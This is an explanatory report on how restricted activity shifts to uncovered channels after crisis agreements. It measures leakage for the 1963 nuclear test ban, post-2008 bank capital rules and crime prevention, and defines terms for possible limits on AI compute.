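# How activity moves around crisis agreements, from nuclear tests and bank lending to limits on AI

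## What does it mean for a restricted activity to be displaced, and how is it measured?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their treaty, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, still allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. All three countries kept testing underground into the 1990s or close to it.

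The treaty is a crisis agreement, meaning one that states, regulators or companies reach soon after an alarming event and because of it, in this case the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Such agreements often restrict the most visible form of a hazardous activity but not other forms that serve the same end. The restricted forms are the activity's covered channels, and the unrestricted forms are its uncovered channels. For instance, the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis covered lending by banks but not by shadow banks, which are firms that supply credit without taking insured deposits and so escape most bank rules.

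Displacement is the increase in activity in an uncovered channel caused by restricting the covered channel. It is hard to measure, mainly because the cause is hard to establish. Activity in an uncovered channel can grow for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and some activity that looks displaced took place in the covered channel all along.

The growth may have begun before the agreement. The United States held its first underground nuclear test in 1951, twelve years before the treaty, and would presumably have held more in the 1960s without it. Growth can also come from a later invention. If a city's shops had installed better alarms in 1985 and burglaries had fallen, the alarms would still not explain the growth of internet fraud by 2005, although both crimes are forms of theft.

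Secret violation differs from displacement because the violator continues the banned activity and hides it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* leaves out the "Vela incident" of 1979, which no government has officially called a nuclear test. Independent experts have strong evidence that it was a test in the atmosphere, probably by Israel with South African help. Both countries had signed the treaty. If the experts are right, better detection would have been the remedy. A wider ban would not have helped, because the treaty already covered atmospheric tests.

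Activity in states that never joined an agreement counts as displacement only if the agreement caused it to grow. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, lists China and France as the two major nuclear powers that stayed out. China held its first nuclear test in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed, but both countries had their own motives for their programs. The case of carbon emissions shows that an agreement can cause activity to grow in states outside it.

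### The leakage rate

The usual measure of displacement is a ratio:

leakage rate = rise in the uncovered channel caused by the rule ÷ fall in the covered channel caused by the rule

The best-known version comes from climate policy, where it is called carbon leakage. The United Nations' panel on climate science, the IPCC (2007), defines this as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. It describes two ways leakage can happen. Factories may move to places with looser rules, or the countries that act may burn less fuel, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. In the second case, no company relocates and no one tries to evade the rule, but the rule still causes the increase outside, so that increase belongs in the numerator.

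Suppose a rule cuts the covered activity by 100 units and causes the uncovered activity to rise by 35. The leakage rate is 35 percent, and total activity falls by 65. The effect on total harm depends on how harmful an uncovered unit is compared with a covered one. If each covered unit does one unit of harm and each uncovered unit does a fifth as much, the 35 new units add 7 units of harm, and total harm falls by 93. If each uncovered unit instead does three times as much harm as a covered one, the new units add 105, and total harm rises by 5. Criminologists call a shift to less harmful activity benign displacement and a shift to more harmful activity malign displacement.

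In general terms, let C be the fall in the covered channel, L the leakage rate and h the harm of an uncovered unit relative to a covered one. The rule removes C units of harm and adds h × L × C, so that

change in total harm = −C × (1 − h × L)

The rule breaks even when h × L = 1, or h = 1 ÷ L. At 35 percent leakage, the break-even harm ratio is about 2.9, which is why a ratio of three produced a small net harm in the example. At 10 percent leakage, an uncovered unit would have to be ten times as harmful as a covered one before the rule did more harm than good, and at 50 percent, twice as harmful. Above 100 percent leakage, total activity has grown, so the rule does net harm even if the new form is somewhat less harmful than the old.

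The leakage rate alone is not enough to judge an agreement. Total harm can fall even if much of the activity moves, provided the new form is much safer, and it can rise even if little moves, when the new form is far more dangerous. The harm ratio also depends on which harm is measured. An underground nuclear test spreads far less fallout than one in the open air but may teach weapon designers nearly as much, so moving tests underground can greatly benefit public health with little or no gain for disarmament.

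### Measuring against what would have happened anyway

Both parts of the ratio measure changes caused by the rule, so both need a baseline, which is an estimate of how much activity each channel would have had without the rule. The IPCC glossary, for example, defines leakage to include only the increase in emissions in unconstrained countries above their baseline levels.

A before-and-after comparison can badly misstate leakage. Suppose covered activity fell from 200 units to 110 after a rule, while uncovered activity rose from 40 to 95. The raw figures give a fall of 90 and a rise of 55, or 61 percent leakage. But if both channels were growing and would have reached 210 and 60 without the rule, then the rule caused a fall of 100 and a rise of 35, and the true rate is 35 percent, as in the earlier example. The comparison can also understate leakage when uncovered activity was already shrinking,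 because activity that stays level after the rule may conceal a good deal of displacement.

The surest way to find a baseline is to compare actors that a rule binds more tightly with similar actors that it binds less. British regulators set each bank its own minimum capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money it must have to absorb losses, and changed these requirements over time. The rules covered British-owned banks and the locally incorporated subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches, which lent in the same market. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), in *Does Macro-Pru Leak?*, used these differences to track lending bank by bank. When requirements tightened, the regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches that competed with them lent more, offsetting about one-third of the regulated banks' cutback. By the formula above, the tightening would have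 done net harm only if the branches' extra loans had been about three times as risky as the loans they replaced.

The gap arose because regulators take such measures country by country and, without reciprocal arrangements, cannot legally apply some of them to every institution that lends within their borders, according to *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, a study on the Bank of England's website.

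Crisis agreements rarely allow such a clean comparison. They usually bind all the main actors on the same day, leaving no similar group outside the rule. The crisis also affects both channels. After a banking crash, for example, banks lend less with or without new rules. Analysts must therefore estimate the baseline from earlier trends or the actors' own plans, and the resulting leakage rate can be no more reliable than that estimate.

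### How often displacement occurs: the evidence from crime

Researchers have counted displacement most carefully in crime prevention, largely because critics have long objected that crime blocked in one place will turn up in another. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, lighting and street closures that make a crime harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 26 percent of the checks pointed to displacement, and 27 percent pointed to the opposite, a spread of benefits in which crime also fell among places or targets that the measure did not protect (a negative leakage rate in the formula). In the 13 studies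 that allowed a full tally, the crime that moved to other places tended to be less than the crime prevented.

The guide also breaks down 572 of the checks by the kind of move:

| Crime might move to another... | Checks | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| kind of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
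| time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Of the 572 checks, 272 looked for movement to another place, and the overall balance between displacement and spreading benefits is reassuring only because of them. The other 300 checks found displacement 84 times and a spread of benefits 52 times. These other kinds of displacement matter for crisis agreements because a government that moves its tests underground, or a borrower who switches from a bank to a shadow bank, is changing method or supplier more than location. Only 49 of the 572 checks looked at changes of method, and 11 of those found displacement.

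The percentages also need care because they measure how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much activity moved, so a figure of 26 percent is not a leakage rate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers independently marked whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or a spread of benefits, and it recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. The counts also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to another police district or take up offenses that victims rarely report.

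Later reviews of policing mostly agree with the 2009 result. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, collected 65 studies of extra policing at the few addresses and street corners where crime concentrates. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime. Where researchers had also looked at the surrounding blocks, the benefits spread there more often than crime moved in. In a Philadelphia trial of foot patrols at 60 violent hot spots, some crime shifted nearby, but *A location discrete choice model of crime* reports that the patrols still prevented a net 53 violent crimes. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots and concluded that displacement was uncommon there too.

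The most serious contrary evidence comes from a 2016 experiment in Bogotá, far larger than any before it, described in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021). The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets but appeared to rise nearby, especially property crime. The researchers could rule out a total reduction of more than 2 percent across the whole area. These estimates are consistent with a leakage rate near 100 percent, but the rate is very uncertain because the direct effects were so small. The average in Braga and colleagues' review already includes an early version of this trial, but an average over many small trials may be a poor guide to what happens when a city acts everywhere at once.

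In an earlier version of the study, Blattman and colleagues suggested that property crime and violence differed because crimes with a sustained motive move, while crimes of passion may not happen at all. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also says that whether crime moves depends on the offender's motive, familiarity with other options, and access to other opportunities nearby. If the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant one, but a career burglar might.

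Governments with weapons programs, banks, and companies that build AI are much more like the burglar. Their motives last for years, they employ experts whose job is to know the alternatives, and they can pay to develop new ones. The crime figures show that displacement is not inevitable, but their rate of about one in four is probably too low a starting guess for crisis agreements. That rate also does not measure how much activity moves, for which the British banking estimate of one-third is a closer precedent.

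### Terms for the AI cases

An AI model gains its abilities in several stages, and a limit may cover only some of them. Each stage uses computing power, or compute. Training compute is the amount used to make a model, and developers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, gives the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In later reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Inference compute is the amount used each time someone runs the finished model, and a model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on intermediate steps. Distillation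 means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. This shift happened without any law capping pretraining, so anyone who measures displacement under a future cap will have to subtract this trend first.

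## Did the 1963 test ban reduce nuclear testing or move it underground?

After 1963, the three countries that negotiated the test ban held no more tests above ground and about 1,200 underground. The ban more or less moved Soviet testing underground, where there had been hardly any before. The same is usually said of testing as a whole, but this is largely wrong for the United States, where most tests were already underground in the year before the treaty.

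### How underground tests came to be left out

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of eight megatons (equal to eight million tons of TNT), according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, but the bomb produced about 15. Fallout, the radioactive debris that settles after an explosion, reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. According to the National Security Archive (2003), the radiation contributed to the death of one crew member, and the case helped start a worldwide campaign against testing. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library.

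The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom first tried to stop all tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three countries stopped testing that November, after a rush of last-minute explosions, and began talks on a permanent ban.

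The talks stalled over underground tests. Fallout reveals an explosion in the air, but an underground one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials wanted the right to inspect the site of any suspicious tremor, and initially asked for 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors there. Soviet officials said that instruments outside their borders were enough. The two sides came close to a deal in the spring of 1960, but in May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the planned summit collapsed.

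The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The world total for 1962 was 178 tests, the most in any year.

By then American diplomats had begun preparing a smaller agreement. James Goodby, who did most of the drafting, describes the work in interviews published by ADST, an oral-history project on American diplomacy. In August 1962 the Western side offered the Soviet Union a choice of two drafts, one for a full ban and one that exempted underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. The exemption was thus in writing two months before the Cuban missile crisis.

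The crisis made both leaders more eager for an agreement but did not settle the inspection dispute. At the end of 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The official American figure had come down to seven or eight, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if the two sides agreed on what inspectors could do. Goodby doubted that the Senate would accept three. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a once-secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives this verification dispute as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963.

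Kennedy announced a new round of talks in a conciliatory speech on June 10, 1963, and in early July Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a ban that didn't cover underground tests. When the negotiators met in Moscow on July 15, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, replied that they preferred a full ban but would accept a limited one "as a first step", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators settled the text in ten days, using Goodby's draft with minor changes.

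### What the treaty bans, and what the Joint Chiefs asked for

Article I bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space and under water. The quoted phrase covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging harbors, because outsiders could not reliably tell them from weapon tests. The article also bans underground explosions whose debris crosses the testing country's borders, and it forbids members to help anyone else carry out a banned explosion. The treaty set up no inspectorate. Each member uses its own instruments to watch the others, as NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* explains.

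Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and testimony against the treaty by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, would probably have defeated it. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could secure American superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. But on August 12 they issued a statement, listed in the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*, that noted their concerns and supported ratification.

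The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions: an aggressive and continuing program of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on October 10.

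The first safeguard matters for any estimate of how much testing the treaty moved underground. To get the treaty through the Senate, the administration promised to keep up underground testing. That promise gave the weapons laboratories a political claim on money for underground tests that they might not have had without the treaty.

### The test counts

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a standard yearly count of nuclear tests. The figures below are from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*. In each cell, the first number is the total for tests above ground, including a few under water, and the second is the total for underground tests.

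| Year | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 / 5 | 16 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1958 | 62 / 15 | 34 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1959 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1960 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1961 | 0 / 10 | 58 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1962 | 39 / 57 | 78 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
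| 1963 | 4 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 1964 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| 1965 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| 1966 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 1967 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 1968 | 0 / 56 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The four American tests above ground in 1963 were probably experiments that used high explosives to scatter plutonium and uranium, not ordinary nuclear explosions. *U.S. Nuclear Tests (1945-1992)* lists four such experiments, conducted jointly with Britain that May and June. If those are the four, neither superpower had set off a nuclear explosion above ground since 1962, and the treaty made an existing pause permanent.

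The United States held 57 of its 96 tests underground in 1962 and averaged 46 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1968. The Soviet Union had held only two underground tests before the treaty, but it held nine in 1964 and averaged 15 a year over the same five years.

### What would have happened without the treaty

Calculating a leakage rate from these counts requires a baseline. The years before the treaty make a poor one because testing stopped for almost three years and then restarted at a record rate. The table below compares the yearly average for 1964 to 1968 with two possible baselines.

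| Baseline | United States | Soviet Union | All three signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 alone | −29% | 18% | 1% |
| Average of 1957 to 1962 | 147% | 47% | 85% |

Both rows assume that testing would have continued at its earlier level, so neither is a true leakage rate. Almost no testing moved underground when measured against 1962, but most of the above-ground testing did when measured against the six-year average. On that second measure, underground tests in the United States rose by more than above-ground tests fell. But countries were catching up in 1962 after the moratorium, and the six-year average includes the moratorium itself, which had collapsed before the ban.

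Most of the American underground tests of the 1960s would probably have taken place without the treaty. The United States had been testing underground all year round since September 1961, and the number of underground tests did not jump after the treaty, with 57 in 1962, 43 in 1963 and 45 in 1964. The treaty may still have moved some testing underground, because without it the underground program might have shrunk once the backlog of designs from the moratorium had cleared. The Joint Chiefs' first safeguard was meant to prevent such a decline.

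Displacement is much more plausible for the Soviet Union. It had shown little interest in underground testing while it could test in the air, but built up a regular underground program as soon as the ban took effect. Even so, its 15 underground tests a year replaced only between roughly a fifth and a half of its earlier testing, depending on which of the two baselines is used.

Counting tests gives a small underground explosion the same weight as a huge one in the air. Measured by explosive energy instead, very little testing moved underground. According to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962 released about 257 megatons, while all countries' underground tests through 1992 released about 90. Soviet underground tests released 38 megatons in total, less than the 50-megaton bomb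 that the Soviet Union exploded over the Arctic in October 1961.

The counts also understate the number of devices that countries fired underground. To save money, testers sometimes set off two to four charges at once, and occasionally as many as eight. These salvos also made the explosions harder to read on distant seismographs. SIPRI counts each salvo as one test and puts the total for all countries at 1,528 underground tests, while UNSCEAR counts each charge separately and puts it at 1,876.

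### Fallout

Strontium-90, which nuclear explosions produce and which the body stores in bone, is a good tracer of fallout because laboratories measured it in rain around the world. The amounts that fell on the northern hemisphere, in petabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity), were:

| Year | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
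| Strontium-90 | 38.9 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 53.4 | 97.0 | 61.3 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.2 |

Fallout dropped by 94 percent in the four years after 1963. The average person's yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963, at 0.11 millisieverts, and had fallen below 0.006 by the 1990s.

The immediate cause of the drop was the pause in testing, not the treaty. Debris from a large explosion stays in the atmosphere for more than a year on average, so the 1963 peak came from bombs exploded in 1961 and 1962, and levels would have fallen in 1964 after any pause. They fell just as sharply during the moratorium, from 38.9 in 1959 to 9.7 in 1960, then rose tenfold by 1963 because the moratorium did not last. The treaty prevented the next round of superpower tests in the air, and the earlier rebound suggests how much such a round would have added.

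France and China stayed outside the treaty. From 1964 on, France held 46 tests in the atmosphere, the last in 1974, and China held 23, the last in 1980. Nothing suggests that the treaty caused either country to test more. Chinese leaders had already decided to build a bomb in the mid-1950s. France moved in the opposite direction from the signatories for a while, testing underground in Algeria until 1966 and then in the atmosphere over the Pacific. From 1968 most new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere came from Chinese tests. But French and Chinese atmospheric tests after the treaty together released about 31 megatons, less than a fifth of the world total for 1962 alone.

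UNSCEAR cites reports that 32 underground tests in Nevada still contaminated land outside the test site after radioactive gas vented through the ground. Some of this debris crossed borders, which Article I of the treaty forbids. State Department officials privately pointed to Soviet "technical violations", but both superpowers kept to a "gentlemen's agreement" and avoided criticizing each other publicly, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

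Still, the harm ratio for fallout is so low that even the highest leakage rate in the table above, 147 percent, would leave a large gain for public health. A 2001 study by two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Burr and Montford cite that study in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* when they call the treaty "a major global public health success", and the record on fallout supports that judgment.

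### Weapons development

The harm ratio was far higher for the arms race, because the signatories' 1,200 later underground tests let them keep proving new warheads. The National Security Archive judges that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who holds that the treaty did little to limit their arms race. The State Department also concedes that it had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

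The growth of nuclear arsenals, which critics sometimes also cite, is weak evidence against the treaty. The world had about 37,000 nuclear weapons in 1965 and more than 60,000 in the late 1980s, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. But a country can build thousands of copies of a design it has already tested, and the American arsenal shrank from 31,000 to 23,000 over the same period while American underground tests continued.

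The ban did constrain weapon designers somewhat, because underground tests were more expensive and very large bombs were impractical to test that way. The biggest underground explosions yielded a few megatons, compared with 15 for Bravo. According to Goodby's later history for the Hoover Institution, Soviet officials had also worried that the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage underground. The Soviet Union's slow start in 1964 fits that concern. These constraints slowed some kinds of work, but both superpowers kept modernizing their weapons.

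### New nuclear states

Kennedy wanted a test ban mainly to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. But the treaty exempted underground tests, and both sides understood that a newcomer could develop a weapon that way. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a ban on atmospheric tests would hold anyone back, though they thought it worth trying.

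Every country that openly became a nuclear power after China did so by testing underground, which the treaty still allowed. India signed the treaty and then held its first nuclear test underground in 1974, calling it a peaceful explosion. All known tests by Pakistan and North Korea were also underground.

Yet far fewer countries tested than Kennedy had feared. Rhodes gives the treaty part of the credit, arguing that underground tests cost much more. The effect is hard to separate from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In July 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the arms control director Paul Warnke told President Carter, in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, that a full test ban was central to preventing further spread. The 1963 treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is less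 certain than its effect on the other two hazards. It probably helped a little by making tests more expensive, and a full ban would probably have helped more.

### How long the gap lasted

The first limit on underground tests came eleven years after the 1963 treaty. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement did not enter into force until December 1990. It limited the size of tests but not their number, and the two countries held 43 tests in 1974 and 50 in 1978.

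Talks among the three original signatories on a full ban resumed in October 1977, but the United States announced in 1982 that it would not continue them. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987, according to the notes to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, but the United States did not follow. In 1988 a group of non-nuclear countries proposed extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests through an amendment conference, which the treaty allows. Any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties, and at the conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block the change.

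Critics of the treaty trace this long delay to 1963. Fallout had made testing a personal concern for people who took little interest in arms control, and the big demonstrations of 1958 were mainly against atmospheric tests. Once those tests stopped, governments could continue testing underground with much less protest. The critics argue that the treaty removed the pressure for a full ban by solving the problem voters cared about.

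The argument is plausible, and the fourteen years that passed before the three countries resumed talks support it. But a full ban was probably not within reach in 1963, because Khrushchev had just withdrawn his last offer of inspections and the Senate was unlikely to accept a ban without them. The most likely alternative to the limited treaty was no treaty, with more testing in the air. Public anger over fallout might eventually have forced a full ban, but it had not done so in the nine years since Bravo, and fallout would have harmed people's health in the meantime. The treaty probably did weaken the movement for a full ban, but it is far from clear that the movement would otherwise have succeeded sooner.

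Testing ended only with the Cold War. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, the United Kingdom in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, and provides for the on-site inspections that had divided the negotiators in 1963. By August 2024, 178 countries had ratified it.

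The comprehensive treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The most recent test in the Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, was North Korea's in September 2017. As of 2026, no treaty in force between the United States and Russia bans underground tests of up to 150 kilotons.

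## Did the banking rules adopted after 2008 push risk into shadow banking?

The bank rules known as Basel III moved some lending from banks to shadow banks. The rules explain only part of shadow banking's growth, which began decades earlier. Whether the shift increased risk depends largely on how the new lenders raise their money.

### How a capital requirement moves a loan

A bank funds its loans partly with shareholders' money, called equity or capital, and partly with deposits and other borrowing. Shareholders take the first losses, so they expect a higher return than depositors. A higher capital requirement forces the bank to fund more of each loan with shareholders' money. That protects depositors and taxpayers, but it raises the interest rate the bank must charge to break even.

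Take a one-year loan of $10 million. Suppose shareholders expect 12 percent, the bank borrows at 4 percent, and running costs and expected losses come to 1 percent of the loan. A nonbank lender has no insured deposits and pays slightly more to borrow, 4.2 percent, but it can choose its own level of equity, here 5 percent. The costs, as a percentage of the loan, are:

| | Bank, 4% equity | Bank, 10% equity | Nonbank, 5% equity |
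|---|---|---|---|
| Return to shareholders | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Interest on borrowed money | 3.84 | 3.60 | 3.99 |
| Running costs and expected losses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Break-even interest rate | 5.32 | 5.80 | 5.59 |

With a 4 percent requirement, the bank can undercut the nonbank. With a 10 percent requirement, the nonbank can undercut the bank by 0.21 percentage points, or $21,000 a year. In general:

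rise in break-even rate = rise in requirement × (cost of equity − cost of borrowing)

Here that is 6 percent of 8 points, or 0.48 points. This loan moves from a bank to a shadow bank once the requirement passes about 7.4 percent. Other loans have different thresholds, so a higher requirement moves only some of them out of banks.

The example assumes that shareholders still want 12 percent after the bank has become safer. If they would settle for 7.2 percent, the bank's costs would not change and no lending would move. Aiyar and colleagues, who studied British bank lending, say equity usually stays expensive because tax systems favor debt and investors tend to mark down a company's shares when it issues new ones.

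A bank that is short of capital can also sell existing loans. A bank with $9 billion of equity and $100 billion of loans has a capital ratio of 9 percent. To reach 10 percent, it can raise $1 billion from shareholders or sell $10 billion of loans, possibly to nonbanks.

### What Basel III changed

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, endorsed Basel III on September 12, 2010, about two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and published the full text that December. Its first accord, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Half of that capital had to be Tier 1, the strongest kind. Basel III raised the minimum, required more of it to be in common shares, and added a buffer that regulators could vary between zero and 2.5 percent over the business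 cycle.

Required capital rose by more than the headline ratios did, because the Committee also stopped counting some weaker kinds of capital. In *Improving resilience*, a 2019 post on their blog Money and Banking, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz estimate that required capital rose roughly tenfold once the new definitions are included. American regulators proposed their own, stricter version in June 2012, and the requirements began to take effect in stages in 2015.

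### Corporate loans

The most detailed evidence on corporate lending comes from a confidential register of large loans made jointly by several lenders, in which American regulators record who holds each share. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used it in *The Rise of Shadow Banking* to follow loans from 1993 to 2014, comparing banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Bad news about the borrower reaches all of these banks, so if the weaker ones sell their shares and the stronger ones keep theirs, the borrower is unlikely to be the reason.

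Banks with less capital sold more of their loans. This link was more than four times as strong for troubled loans, which tie up more capital, as for sound ones, and it was stronger when banks had trouble raising money. Nonbanks bought much of what the banks sold. When a loan's bank lenders had capital ratios 2.1 percentage points lower, a typical difference, the nonbank share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, about a seventh above its average.

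Low capital might still reflect some other weakness that leads a bank to sell loans. The researchers therefore used unexpected changes in the American proposal of June 2012. One concerned mortgage servicing rights, which let a bank collect borrowers' payments for a fee. Banks had been able to count these rights for up to half of their common equity, and the proposal cut the limit to a tenth. Banks with large servicing businesses suddenly faced a capital shortfall unrelated to their corporate loans.

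The banks with larger shortfalls sold more corporate loans in the next quarter, and the nonbank share of those loans rose. A requirement one point higher raised the chance that a bank would sell a given loan share by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.5 percent a quarter. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same test on the quarter before the announcement.

This is strong evidence that Basel III caused some displacement. The effect in a single quarter was modest, though it could add up over several years. The effect can't be converted into a leakage rate because the study did not total the changes on either side.

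### Mortgages

Shadow banks' share of new American home loans roughly doubled between 2007 and 2015. A 2018 study by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, compared areas where local banks faced heavier new burdens with areas where the burdens were lighter. Banks pulled back more where the burdens were heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

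The researchers then built a model of the mortgage market and used it to attribute about 60 percent of the growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology, mainly online lenders that made borrowing more convenient. An earlier draft gave 55 and 35 percent, so the split depends somewhat on modeling choices.

The 60 percent figure, sometimes read as the effect of Basel III, covers four burdens: higher capital requirements, the new treatment of servicing rights, lawsuits over past mortgage lending, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. The lawsuits would have driven banks out of risky mortgages even without Basel III. The figure is also a share of shadow banks' growth, not of the banks' retreat, so it is not a leakage rate.

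Capital rules also play a smaller role in a later model by Buchak and colleagues than critics of the rules often suggest. In that model, central bank purchases of mortgage securities affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do.

Similar shifts have appeared in smaller markets. Irani and colleagues cite research showing that German consumer lending moved to peer-to-peer websites after 2010 as capital requirements tightened. They also cite a study in which American borrowers switched from bank credit cards to finance companies after a law restricted card issuers.

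### A leakage rate from Britain

The only one of these studies that yields a leakage rate is the British one by Aiyar and colleagues, who found that foreign banks' branches made up about a third of the regulated banks' cutback. Their arithmetic is simple. When tighter requirements cut regulated banks' lending growth by 1 percent, the branches' lending growth rose by 3 percent. But the average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, and there were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks. So:

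leakage rate = 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 33 percent

The true rate was probably higher, because the calculation leaves out bond markets, lenders abroad and domestic nonbanks. The study also found that banks met tighter requirements by lending less, with no significant rise in their capital. Of the ways banks can meet such requirements, cutting lending leaves the largest gap for other lenders to fill.

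The figure is a limited guide to the effects of Basel III, because the data run from 1998 to 2007, before the crisis, and the lenders that stepped in were banks subject to their home countries' capital rules. These banks already had British offices and customers, which a new private lending fund would have needed time to build up. Leakage to shadow banks may therefore have started lower and grown.

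### Risk that moved within the same company

Large American banks belong to holding companies that also own nonbank businesses, such as brokers, consumer lenders and insurers. In *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Cetorelli and Kundu (2026) found that the holding companies moved equity from their nonbank businesses into their banks to meet the requirements that took effect from 2015.

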